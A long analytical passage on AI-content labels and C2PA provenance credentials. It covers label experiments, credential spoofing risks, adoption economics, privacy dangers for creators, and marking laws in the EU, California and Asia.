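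Most recent experiments study AI labels, which are what viewers usually see. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more careful ones, with 1,354 participants from the US and EU. Everyone judged the same 24 posts, 12 with AI-generated images and 12 with human-made ones. In each set, six posts made a true claim and six a false one. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels with some errors.

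| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. The intended benefit was small. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.

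To measure the labels' overall effect, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated each person's sensitivity, which is how well they separate true claims from false ones, regardless of how readily they believe claims in general. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Guessing gives zero. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so the labels had, if anything, made people slightly worse at the task, though the drop was only just significant.

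The study's mix of posts may exaggerate the harm, because true stories with realistic AI pictures are still uncommon. The researchers could not find enough of them and wrote some captions themselves. The other side effect is more worrying, because real photographs with false captions are very common. A labeling policy aimed at AI fakes could make people slightly more likely to believe an old riot photo reposted as today's news.

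*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found a similar spillover among 877 Instagram users in Germany. Participants judged whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Six of the posts contained AI images, and the two treatment groups saw labels on three of those. Labels reading "AI-generated" or "Misleading" both lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much. The spillover was small, but on a real platform it would apply to every unlabelled fake.

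Even a label that people believe may not stop the content from influencing them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people deepfake confessions in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who accepted the warning that the video was fake. Results for text are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy in a representative UK sample but had few wider consequences. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points whether or not the label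 named an AI as the author, although most participants believed the label.

More detail might help people use labels better, but the evidence is limited. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) built a prototype that lets creators mark the AI-generated parts of an image and explain why they used AI, and lets viewers blur those parts. Fifteen viewers used it to assess nine posts about the US–Iran conflict. They consulted the explanations and became more aware of partial AI edits, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust the image. LeeYouk also cites research on news disclosures in which readers said they preferred detail but trusted the detailed versions less. Creators who know this have a reason to disclose as little as possible.

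In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of those who had seen the labels still wanted them on real platforms. But 67.3% of the group with perfectly accurate labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, so it would be hard to convince people that even a flawless system was accurate.

### Real photographs labelled as AI

In 2024, Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI", including real photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recount that users complained of false flags and that Meta hurriedly changed the wording to "AI info". The new label avoided calling real photographs synthetic, but it also gave viewers less information, because they had to tap for an explanation of whether AI had created the picture or only touched it up.

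The difficulty arises because one label covers a range of AI uses. Some photo apps automatically retouch pictures with AI, and the photographer may not know. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator did not disclose this for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

Young and colleagues show how someone could exploit this. They use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. In their first scenario, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph uses an AI tool to make an insignificant change to it. The tool accurately records that AI modified part of the picture and signs the record. If a platform then reduces this record to "AI-generated", that label will lead viewers to dismiss the photograph, even though every signature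 is valid and every statement in the manifest is true.

Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture was edited, with a thumbnail of the original if possible. A viewer could then see that AI had altered a patch of sky above the demonstrators but not the crowd. They also want platforms to let people download the full manifest, since a feed has no room for it. Both measures help a fact-checker more than someone scrolling, who will see only the first few words of the label. Starting with "AI edited part of this photo" would be better than "AI info", though viewers still would not know whether the edit mattered.

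### AI images presented as photographs

In the second, opposite scenario, someone uses a certificate stolen from a device to sign an AI-generated image with a statement that a camera captured it. An app that trusts the certificate will present the image as a photograph. The Nikon Z6III produced much the same result without a stolen certificate.

More detail would not help here, because the details are false. The app needs an up-to-date list of trusted signers. For thefts that nobody has reported yet, it also needs a display that reflects the certificate's security level. Young and colleagues suggest displaying a signature from a poorly secured device in a way that discourages people from relying on it too much. An app could also name the device or company behind the statement, which would give a journalist something to investigate. YouTube's wording, "Captured with a camera", sounds like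 the platform's own finding.

A cruder way to deceive viewers is to paste the Content Credentials symbol onto a picture, which anyone can do without a certificate. Visible AI watermarks can be faked the same way. A platform can reduce this risk by placing its own indicator outside the picture and linking it to the signed record, but this helps only viewers who know where to look. Young and colleagues also propose that platforms check whether a visible mark agrees with the file's validated credential.

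They advise more broadly that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. The tools would then hide unsigned camera metadata, which anyone can rewrite to make an old disaster look current. This would prevent many false impressions, but most pictures would then appear without any provenance.

### What a missing credential tells a viewer

How much a missing credential should worry a viewer depends on how many genuine pictures have one. Suppose the viewer starts out thinking that a picture is as likely to be fake as genuine, and that fakes never carry a camera credential. If c is the share of genuine pictures that arrive with one, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

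P(fake | no credential) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)) = 1 / (2 − c)

If c is 0.22%, the share of news images with credentials in IPTC's July crawl, a missing credential raises the probability of a fake from 50% to about 50.06%, which is too small a change to justify changing one's mind. If c is 90%, the probability rises to about 91%. Out of 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake pictures, 100 of the genuine ones and all the fakes would lack a credential, so 1,000 of the 1,100 pictures without one would be fake.

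The starting assumption matters as well. The last column below supposes that only one picture in ten is fake.

| Genuine pictures with a credential | Probability of a fake if the credential is missing, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 50.06% | 10.02% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of the pictures a given person sees are fake. IPTC's 0.22% includes credentials from AI companies, so the share of genuine photographs with a camera credential could be lower. The assumption that fakes never carry a camera credential is also too optimistic, as the Z6III case showed.

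In this calculation, c has to count only the credentials that reach the viewer. If 90% of genuine photographs were signed but a platform deleted 19 of every 20 credentials, c would be 4.5%, and a missing credential would raise the probability of a fake only to about 51%. Even if every phone signed its photographs, viewers on that platform would therefore learn almost nothing from a missing credential.

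A missing AI label is also weak evidence, in this case that a picture is genuine. If platforms labelled a third of all fakes, as in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, and never mislabelled a real picture, a missing label would lower the probability that a picture is fake from 50% to only about 40%. It is therefore reasonable for viewers to trust unlabelled pictures slightly more, as the German participants did, but not to assume that they are genuine.

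### Doubt about people without credentials

The table also shows that a missing credential is informative only once most honest people have one, and at that point it casts doubt on the honest people who don't. The overall rate of credential use can be badly wrong for them. In a town where nobody owns a signing phone, genuine and fake pictures alike lack credentials, so a missing one isn't evidence either way. But a distant viewer who knows only that 90% of genuine pictures have credentials would still raise their estimate of the chance that a picture from the town is fake from 50% to 91%.

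The human-rights video organisation WITNESS raised this concern in the title of a March 2025 essay, *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide: Content With or Without Provenance*. Young and colleagues cite the essay when they discuss citizens who film abuses or atrocities without access to provenance tools. WITNESS has helped to build such tools and does not oppose the technology, but it objects to treating unsigned footage as suspect, including footage from people who avoid signing because a record might expose them.

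Supporters of C2PA reply that real footage is already under suspicion. As viewers learn what AI can produce, people with something to hide can dismiss authentic evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend"). Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, argue that a digital signature on the original is "the only trustable protection" against this. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) claim less in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*. They call provenance necessary infrastructure for transparent and defensible content, but accept that belief also depends on emotion, circumstances and people's relationship with the source.

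Supporters can also reasonably argue that credentials are useful before they become common. A valid camera credential can support a particular photograph even if hardly any other picture has one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes this asymmetry and recommends starting where authenticity matters most, such as election information and evidence for courts. The demonstration photograph would benefit from its credential today if the reader could see it, and nobody would need to trust a bystander's unsigned video any less.

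This answer depends on viewers and platforms treating a missing credential as neutral, and not all supporters want that. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day raise doubts. Young and colleagues expect that people may become more sceptical of unsigned media as credentials spread, whatever the designers intend. They suggest that tools might then indicate when they cannot establish provenance, and that viewers may need other evidence to judge the picture. For now, a notice that many genuine pictures have no credential would be more accurate than a warning symbol. But the experiments with AI labels give little reason to expect that people will treat a missing credential as neutral. Young and colleagues say more research is needed on how people react to a mixture of signed and unsigned media.

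## Costs, benefits and privacy risks for those who must take part

A camera maker, a photographer, a software firm, a newspaper and a social platform all have to spend something for the demonstration photograph to reach a reader with its credential. Most of the documented costs are modest, but the benefits often go to someone other than the company that pays. Taking part can also reduce people's privacy.

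### What each participant pays and gains

Camera makers have to protect keys, arrange certificates and examine every function that feeds the signing software, and they charge professionals for the result. Canon (2026) requires paid activation for the authenticity system it began rolling out in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May. Under Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, photojournalists need a licence and a certificate, and news organisations pay for the website that validates their pictures. The Digital Picture's *Sony Launches New Camera Authenticity Solution Feature* reported that Sony later put the licence on sale to more professionals. PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025) reported that it then began offering licences for video. A company that sells signing as a professional extra has little reason to switch it on for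 everyone. Phone makers have to supply certificates for millions of devices without knowing whether buyers care.

A freelance photographer who pays for a licence gets little from it on social platforms, which mostly delete or hide the credential. The picture desk gains more, because it can check files from photographers it doesn't know.

A newspaper that wants to sign in its own name needs an identity certificate, which IPTC says costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. Whether the newspaper buys signing software or puts its own through C2PA's certification, IPTC expects most of the cost to come from fitting the system into the newsroom's production process. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026) lists the work that remains once the free code library is working: key protection, access controls, conformance testing, legal paperwork, monitoring,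 and updates whenever the specification changes. Shanley's employer, DigiCert, sells a service that does this work, but the list fits IPTC's assessment.

Editing software is a weak point in many newsrooms. Adobe Premiere keeps the credentials of imported clips and includes them in the exported file, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap*. But 小寺 (2026) writes in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a Japanese report on a broadcasters' summit in Tokyo, that specialist news-editing programs do not support credentials. A station's asset-management systems, video servers and encoders would need to support them too.

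Software firms also have to make the provenance record readable. Avid (2025), which sells newsroom software, estimates that the manifest might fill 14 pages for a "simple" image and close to 100 for a video made from a dozen clips. Adobe can recover its costs from large companies. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes an Adobe product for brands and publishers worried about copyright and disclosure. A maker of specialist news software has fewer customers to cover its costs, and most of the benefit goes to people who see the video later.

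Signing is easiest for AI developers, because their users are online and a server can sign every file. Goedecke, in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, expects large AI companies to invest heavily in signing because it signals that they care about safety and may head off regulation. They get these benefits even if nobody reads the credential, which may explain why AI images dominate the signed files in circulation. Goedecke cites figures from FotoForensics, a picture-analysis site, where roughly 600 of the 900,000 images processed in a year are signed, and nearly all of those are AI-generated.

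Platforms get a ready-made signal for labelling those images. IPTC argues that credentials would also reduce moderation work and give audiences a reason to trust one platform over another. To get these benefits, a platform has to read several kinds of record, sign the files it re-encodes, design labels and handle complaints about them. When the file is a camera photograph, the photographer, the newspaper and the viewer get much of the benefit, but they don't pay the platform for it.

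Viewers may gain the most, but they have the least influence. A viewer can install a browser extension or upload a picture to a checking site, but that doesn't change what the platform shows anyone else.

### The coordination problem

A signature is worth little to a photographer until platforms show it, and showing signatures is worth little to a platform until many uploads carry one. A simple model shows how both sides can get stuck. Suppose that signing a picture costs the photographer c, and that the signature would be worth v if every viewer saw it. If the credential appears in only a share d of views, signing pays when:

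d × v > c

Suppose also that reading and showing credentials costs the platform k, and would be worth w if every upload had one. If a share s of uploads is signed, the work pays when:

s × w > k

If signing a photo costs a photographer 5 cents, and the credential would be worth 50 cents if every view showed it, the photographer should sign only when at least a tenth of views will show it. A platform with the same threshold won't display credentials while only 1% of its uploads are signed. Neither gains by acting alone, even though both would benefit if they acted together.

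Platforms already use credentials to label AI pictures whose creators hid nothing. Goedecke therefore goes too far when he calls signing only AI images pointless and thinks credentials won't help consumers until nearly every camera and phone signs. He is right about viewers trying to catch a deceiver, because a deceiver can delete the credential.

Some of the evidence fits the model. Camera makers and publishers told PetaPixel that they were waiting for each other. AI developers had their own reasons to sign, so platforms received signed AI files, and AI labels are now much more common than notices that a camera took a picture.

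However, the model is a poor excuse for companies that can both sign media and read the signatures. Google makes a phone that signs photos and owns YouTube, where it has begun to identify some camera footage. Meta runs an image generator and the platforms where people post the generated pictures. It could have signed the pictures and read the signatures without any other company's help, but in March 2026 it seemed to be doing neither.

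Critics have long suspected that large firms are unwilling to do the work. When Leica released the first camera with built-in credentials, Fstoppers' *Content Credentials (Probably) Won’t Save Photojournalism* argued that joining a coalition was good publicity, but that manufacturers and developers had to do more than "pay lip service" to the technology. IPTC's managing director later made a similar criticism of platforms.

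Goedecke offers a defence based on cost. A manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which he says is "big money" at the scale of social media. But at 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion files would take up 100 terabytes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, one copy would cost about $2,000 a month, or about $2 million a month for a trillion files. Backups and sending a manifest with every view would add to this, though a platform could send the manifest only when someone taps the label. These sums are small for the largest platforms, and engineering time probably costs more.

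A better defence is that platforms have reason to doubt the benefit. Meta's "Made with AI" label angered photographers, and there is little experimental evidence that AI labels help people judge what is true. The critics may be right that platforms lack the will, but if the reluctance is a sensible business decision, campaigning alone is unlikely to change it.

### Why HTTPS spread faster

HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, once had a similar problem. Site owners usually had to buy a certificate and install it by hand, and many visitors never noticed whether they had. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates, and its software renewed them automatically. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began marking every page without HTTPS as "Not secure", which made sites that hadn't adopted it look worse to visitors.

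Since May 2026, SSL.com has offered makers of certified products a free C2PA signing certificate, valid for one year and at the lower of C2PA's two security levels. Grove, who runs the company, hopes in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that free certificates will help C2PA become as widespread as TLS, which HTTPS relies on. The company's product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, lists 2,500 free timestamps a year, although Grove's post promises up to 10,000. A newspaper signing 100 pictures a day would use up 2,500 in 25 days.

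C2PA's assessment of a product has been a bigger obstacle than the certificate's price. Let's Encrypt only needs to check that an applicant controls a web address, which a program can do in seconds. Assessing a product takes far more work, so there is a queue.

Browser warnings are harder to copy for media. Chrome could warn its users about every unprotected site because they reached those sites through Chrome. People see pictures in many different programs, often social apps, whose owners would have to put warnings on their own feeds.

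Chrome's warning was also true no matter how few sites used HTTPS, because someone on the network could read or alter an unencrypted page. A missing credential, by contrast, doesn't show that anything is wrong with a photograph. In its deployment guidance, C2PA still advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously", which would currently apply to almost every genuine picture online.

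HTTPS also had the advantage of protecting one connection at a time. A shop that installed it protected its customers' passwords that day, whatever other sites did. A delivery network between the site and the reader could set up its own encrypted connection to the reader. A photograph's credential, by contrast, has to survive every company that handles the file, so one careless company can waste what the others spent.

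### The cost of competing schemes

Organisations that check files have to support every scheme their sources use. If 100 newsrooms each had to connect to ten systems, they would need 1,000 connections in total, compared with 100 for a single shared standard. A newsroom that can read C2PA credentials needs other tools for Google's SynthID, Apple's reference images and Meta's Content Seal.

With watermarks, some of this fragmentation is hard to avoid. IPTC says developers keep their methods secret because others could easily reverse-engineer a published one, and it expects there will always be many systems. According to IPTC, the C2PA specification requires validators to query every watermarking system on C2PA's list, but that list leaves out SynthID. OpenAI has decided to use SynthID alongside C2PA, which reduces the number of schemes but makes people who check OpenAI's pictures more dependent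 on a competitor's technology.

IPTC describes a partial remedy called signposting. A company adds a second, openly documented watermark, such as Adobe's TrustMark, which identifies the proprietary system a validator should query. This would prevent many failed lookups. However, an attacker can remove an open watermark fairly easily, and stacking watermarks can cause detection errors. C2PA includes signposting in its implementation guidance but not in its specification.

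A company with its own scheme can decide who can use the detector and when to change the format. Newsrooms and fact-checkers then must pay for the extra integration work, even though they had no say in those decisions.

### Privacy risks for creators

C2PA's own certificates identify products, but a companion specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) lets a person or organisation add a signed identity. A newspaper wants its name on its pictures, but other people can put themselves in danger by adding theirs.

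WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, released in July 2026, examines these dangers through seven scenarios. WITNESS presented them in Geneva and summarised them in *Trustworthy by Design*. The scenarios are hypothetical, but the one Masnick (2026) quotes in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* relies on ordinary software defaults.

In this scenario, a documentary filmmaker installs a C2PA-enabled program because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country during setup, and the program attaches her account details to every file she exports unless she finds and changes an option in an advanced menu. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She makes the clip without AI and sends it anonymously to a press-freedom organisation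 abroad, but the file includes her name.

WITNESS also warns that a state could collect an activist photographer's manifests from an online repository and combine their locations, times and device identifiers to map months of movements, even if no single file revealed much. Without any change to the C2PA specification, a government could also require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials.

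The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) raises similar concerns about location and identity data. It cites an assessment of possible harms in which C2PA itself accepts that tools using the standard "may result in human rights violations" and that state actors might misuse the system.

C2PA's main safeguards are opt-in use and redaction. It calls on developers to let creators choose whether to include personal details, but the World Privacy Forum warns that products could override this guidance. The filmmaker technically had a choice, but her distributors required the software and its designers chose the default. C2PA advises organisations in its deployment guidance to ask whether a tool applies credentials automatically, rather than relying on individuals to enable a setting. That is sensible for a government press office, but it can expose a source if the automatic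 record includes a name.

Redaction doesn't help someone who doesn't know the information is there. The World Privacy Forum also notes that signers cannot redact every type of assertion, and quotes C2PA's admission that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. IPTC says many tools do not yet implement redaction well. For now it recommends "clean slate stamping", in which a publisher removes all existing credentials and signs a new one containing only what it is willing to vouch for. This would protect the photographer at the demonstration, but readers would have to trust the newspaper about where the picture came from.

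Goedecke is less worried about whistleblowers. He expects that they already strip metadata, says credentials are just as easy to remove, and argues that signed provenance helps them rebut claims that their footage is AI-generated. The first two points don't help the filmmaker, who didn't know there was anything to remove. Removing the credential might not have protected her anyway. If her program had also watermarked the clip and deposited its manifest in a public repository, the lookup that restores a newspaper's lost credential could also restore her name.

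Experts disagree about whether anonymous footage can be verified. Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes, says that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. He suggests that creators identify themselves to a trusted news organisation, which then signs the content publicly. But a government might force the organisation to name its source. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, therefore considers a photographer who wants to prove an affiliation with an agency such as Reuters or AFP without the agency being able to tell which photographer signed. Cryptographers have methods for proving that someone belongs to a group without revealing which member it is, so Reinitz's claim seems too strong. However, these methods hide only the signer, and the location or the footage itself could still identify the photographer.

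### Broadcasters and others who benefit directly

The incentive to sign media is stronger when the organisation that pays for signing also uses the result. A broadcaster can control much of the route from camera to audience, and it benefits directly if it can show that footage with its logo is genuine. France Télévisions signs the video of its daily news broadcast, according to IPTC. The German broadcaster WDR has built a video player that shows credentials to its audience, so it doesn't have to wait for social platforms to display them.

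News agencies have a similar interest because they sell footage to clients who need to trust it. Sony and Reuters have presented a near-live workflow meant to preserve credentials through editing, packaging and distribution (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). AFP and the software company Dalet are working on a trial of signed news video, due in the first quarter of 2027 (久遠, 2026, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*). An AFP executive wants to go beyond the EU's rules for AI output and mark all content, whether or not AI made it. Governments also want people to recognise their material, and the UK's Government Communications service announced in October 2026 that it was trialling credentials on its own content.

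The case for signing is especially strong in wartime, when an opponent can spread fakes and also dismiss real footage as fabricated. 小寺 uses the experience of Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, to argue that the main task has shifted from exposing fakes to signing genuine material. SSL.com lists Suspilne among the organisations that trust its service, though that doesn't show how much of its output Suspilne signs. A broadcaster in this position has reason to start signing before most viewers know what a credential is, because it can give the signed original to other newsrooms and investigators.

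Even these organisations depend on their suppliers. 小寺 recommends that broadcasters write C2PA support into their purchasing requirements and measure how many credentials survive their production process. Such requirements give software firms a commercial reason to add support, which individual viewers can't provide. However, Japanese stations cannot yet carry credentials in their broadcast signal, and IPTC knew of no C2PA live-streaming system in regular use in July 2026.

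An insurer could use an even simpler arrangement, asking customers to photograph damage with an app it had approved and checking the credentials itself. It would save money on every false claim it caught, and it wouldn't need social platforms to preserve the credentials or the public to understand a label. A customer could still photograph a staged scene.

Someone presenting a recording in court can likewise hand over the original file with its credential intact. But validators have trouble with expired and revoked certificates, so a lawyer would still want testimony from the person who made the recording, or other evidence of its origin.

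## Laws that require marking of AI-generated content

Most companies have less reason to pay for credentials than broadcasters or insurers do, but several governments now require some of the work. Their rules mainly cover companies that generate content with AI. California's law also covers social platforms and cameras, which matters more to the photojournalist at the demonstration.

### What Article 50 requires

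Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. A provider whose system generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art.

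Under the EU AI Act, deployers must tell people when an image, audio recording or video is a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The notice must appear by the time a person first encounters the content. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a notice that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of them.

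Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test in September, before that transition ended, so a provider whose generator left files unmarked then was not necessarily breaking the law.

Companies had to start complying with Article 50 before the official guidelines on it took effect. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, endorsed the text of the guidelines but stated that they would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page described them as adopted and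 offered the translations.

*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes who and what the rules cover under the draft guidelines. They cover companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. Spellchecking and format conversion are generally exempt, and routine colour correction does not usually make a photo a deepfake. A company that only hosts or transmits other people's AI content is generally not a deployer, although separate EU legislation places duties on the largest platforms.

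Article 50 therefore does little to prevent the loss of credentials where most of them disappear. A social platform that deletes a generator's credential while recompressing a picture does not generally violate it, nor does a camera maker that never signs anything.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 sets goals without naming a technique. A voluntary code from June 2026 provides the details. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Companies that sign can use its measures to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess those methods case by case.

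Signatories still have no safe harbour. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that national authorities can investigate what a signatory has actually done. Garina puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is based on the view that no single marking technique currently meets all four legal requirements. It generally requires two layers for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs: signed, timestamped metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content, and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs no mark. Fingerprints and logs are optional and can't replace the two layers.

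The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. If so, the EU has made a voluntary industry standard close to compulsory for large AI developers. The Code also requires signatories to protect their signing keys, except where that isn't possible, "for example in a local deployment scenario". The exception is realistic, but it allows weak signatures on ordinary computers, where Young and colleagues found signing hardest to secure.

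### Detection tools and robustness

Providers that sign the Code must offer a free tool for checking whether their systems made a given file. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but may never charge journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or regulators. The tool must report what its answer is based on, such as metadata or a watermark, and provide a signed copy of the result on request. If people have to upload content to check it, the provider must delete it immediately afterwards, which should help with the privacy problems McCollum found in existing checking tools.

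Attackers can also test their methods against public detectors, as Young and colleagues warned. Bontcheva and colleagues allow providers to restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, because those results are less reliable. Detectors for pictures and video that reach the general public must be public, and the Code encourages rate limits to hinder abuse.

The marks and detectors together must still work after ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, screenshots, and filming a screen. Providers must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal or copying. But the Code sets no passing threshold. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests its system against internal benchmarks, and the authorities may review the results. Two companies could therefore both report good robustness after running tests of very different difficulty.

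Signatories to the Code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that a newsroom doesn't have to try one company's detector after another. They can use a common interface that routes queries to the right detector, a public signpost in the content, a detector shared by several companies, or something comparable. This requirement is the part of the Code most likely to save fact-checkers time, and it addresses the gaps in C2PA's list of lookup services.

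### What changed after the first draft

The experts published their first draft on 17 December 2025. Cooley's *EU AI Act* describes its demands, several of which later became optional.

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints or logs | Where necessary | Optional |
| Detecting AI content that has no mark | Suggested for detectors from makers of general-purpose models | Optional, because the methods are not mature enough |
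| Models with downloadable weights | Marking built into the weights during training | Model makers encouraged to add watermarking |
| Visible labels | Common categories for "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" | No common categories; optional EU icons |
| Human review of published text | A log of the reviewer and approval date | A named person with editorial responsibility, but no record of each review |

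The drafters did tighten some points, such as the February deadline for watermark detectors, and added privacy wording. WITNESS (2026) had objected that the March draft's measure on signed metadata, the main way to comply, did not acknowledge privacy concerns. The final version encourages providers to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", and says that personal data included when necessary or at a user's request must comply with EU data protection law. That would help someone in the position of WITNESS's filmmaker only if the software left out her name by default.

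Without the two categories, companies no longer have to decide when AI assistance becomes AI generation, but a basic "AI" icon can again label a retouched photograph the same way as a fabricated one. Freshfields reports that icons with an added word such as "modified" scored significantly better for noticeability and clarity in user tests. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage deployers to add that information but don't require it. They do require the icon or an equivalent label to be recognisable without a click, a standard that two in five of Instagram's AI labels failed in August.

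### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission counted 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic applies its marks worldwide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, so the Code has some effect outside Europe.

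Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe, IBM and TikTok's parent company ByteDance were not on the list of signatories. Adobe's files may still carry credentials. Meta did sign, but the Code only "encourages" signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata on AI content, so Meta's signature doesn't guarantee that Instagram will preserve it.

Chinese developers of large language models, as a group, did not sign. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that they face higher compliance costs in Europe if they don't sign and possible conflict with Chinese export restrictions if they do. The law still applies to them when they serve EU users.

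### California's rules for platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, originally covered only AI providers. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the providers' start date to match the EU's and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and makers of capture devices.

| Start date | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; offer users a visible one; provide a free detection tool |
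| 1 January 2027 | Social, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show users that it is available, let them inspect it, and not knowingly strip it where that is technically feasible |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host AI models for download | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures |
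| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders, for newly produced devices | Offer a hidden disclosure and switch it on by default, where technically feasible |

As far as is feasible and reasonable, the hidden disclosure must include the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Unlike the EU's rule, this requirement does not cover text. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

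The platform duties would help the photojournalist most. A platform that now discards the newspaper's manifest would have to look for it and give readers a way to inspect it. The duties cover data that identifies camera pictures as well as data that identifies AI-generated ones. The Act also distinguishes information about a device or system from information that could identify a person, which AI providers' detection tools must not reveal. Default signing on phones would include many of the bystanders whom the professional camera schemes leave out.

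The rule for hosting sites goes further than the EU's final Code on downloadable models, but it can't stop someone from downloading a compliant model and disabling the part that adds the mark.

### China, South Korea and India

The three Asian countries rely less on signed records, and more on visible labels and on platforms.

| Country | Main marking duty | Duty on platforms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
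| China | Visible labels for many kinds of AI content, plus metadata naming the provider | Check metadata and tell viewers whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | AI companies must disclose generated output, and make realistic deepfakes clearly recognisable | No general duty to check uploads | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace period for fines |
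| India | Prominent labels, plus permanent metadata or other provenance markers where feasible | Large social platforms must ask users to declare AI content and verify their answers | In force since 20 February 2026 |

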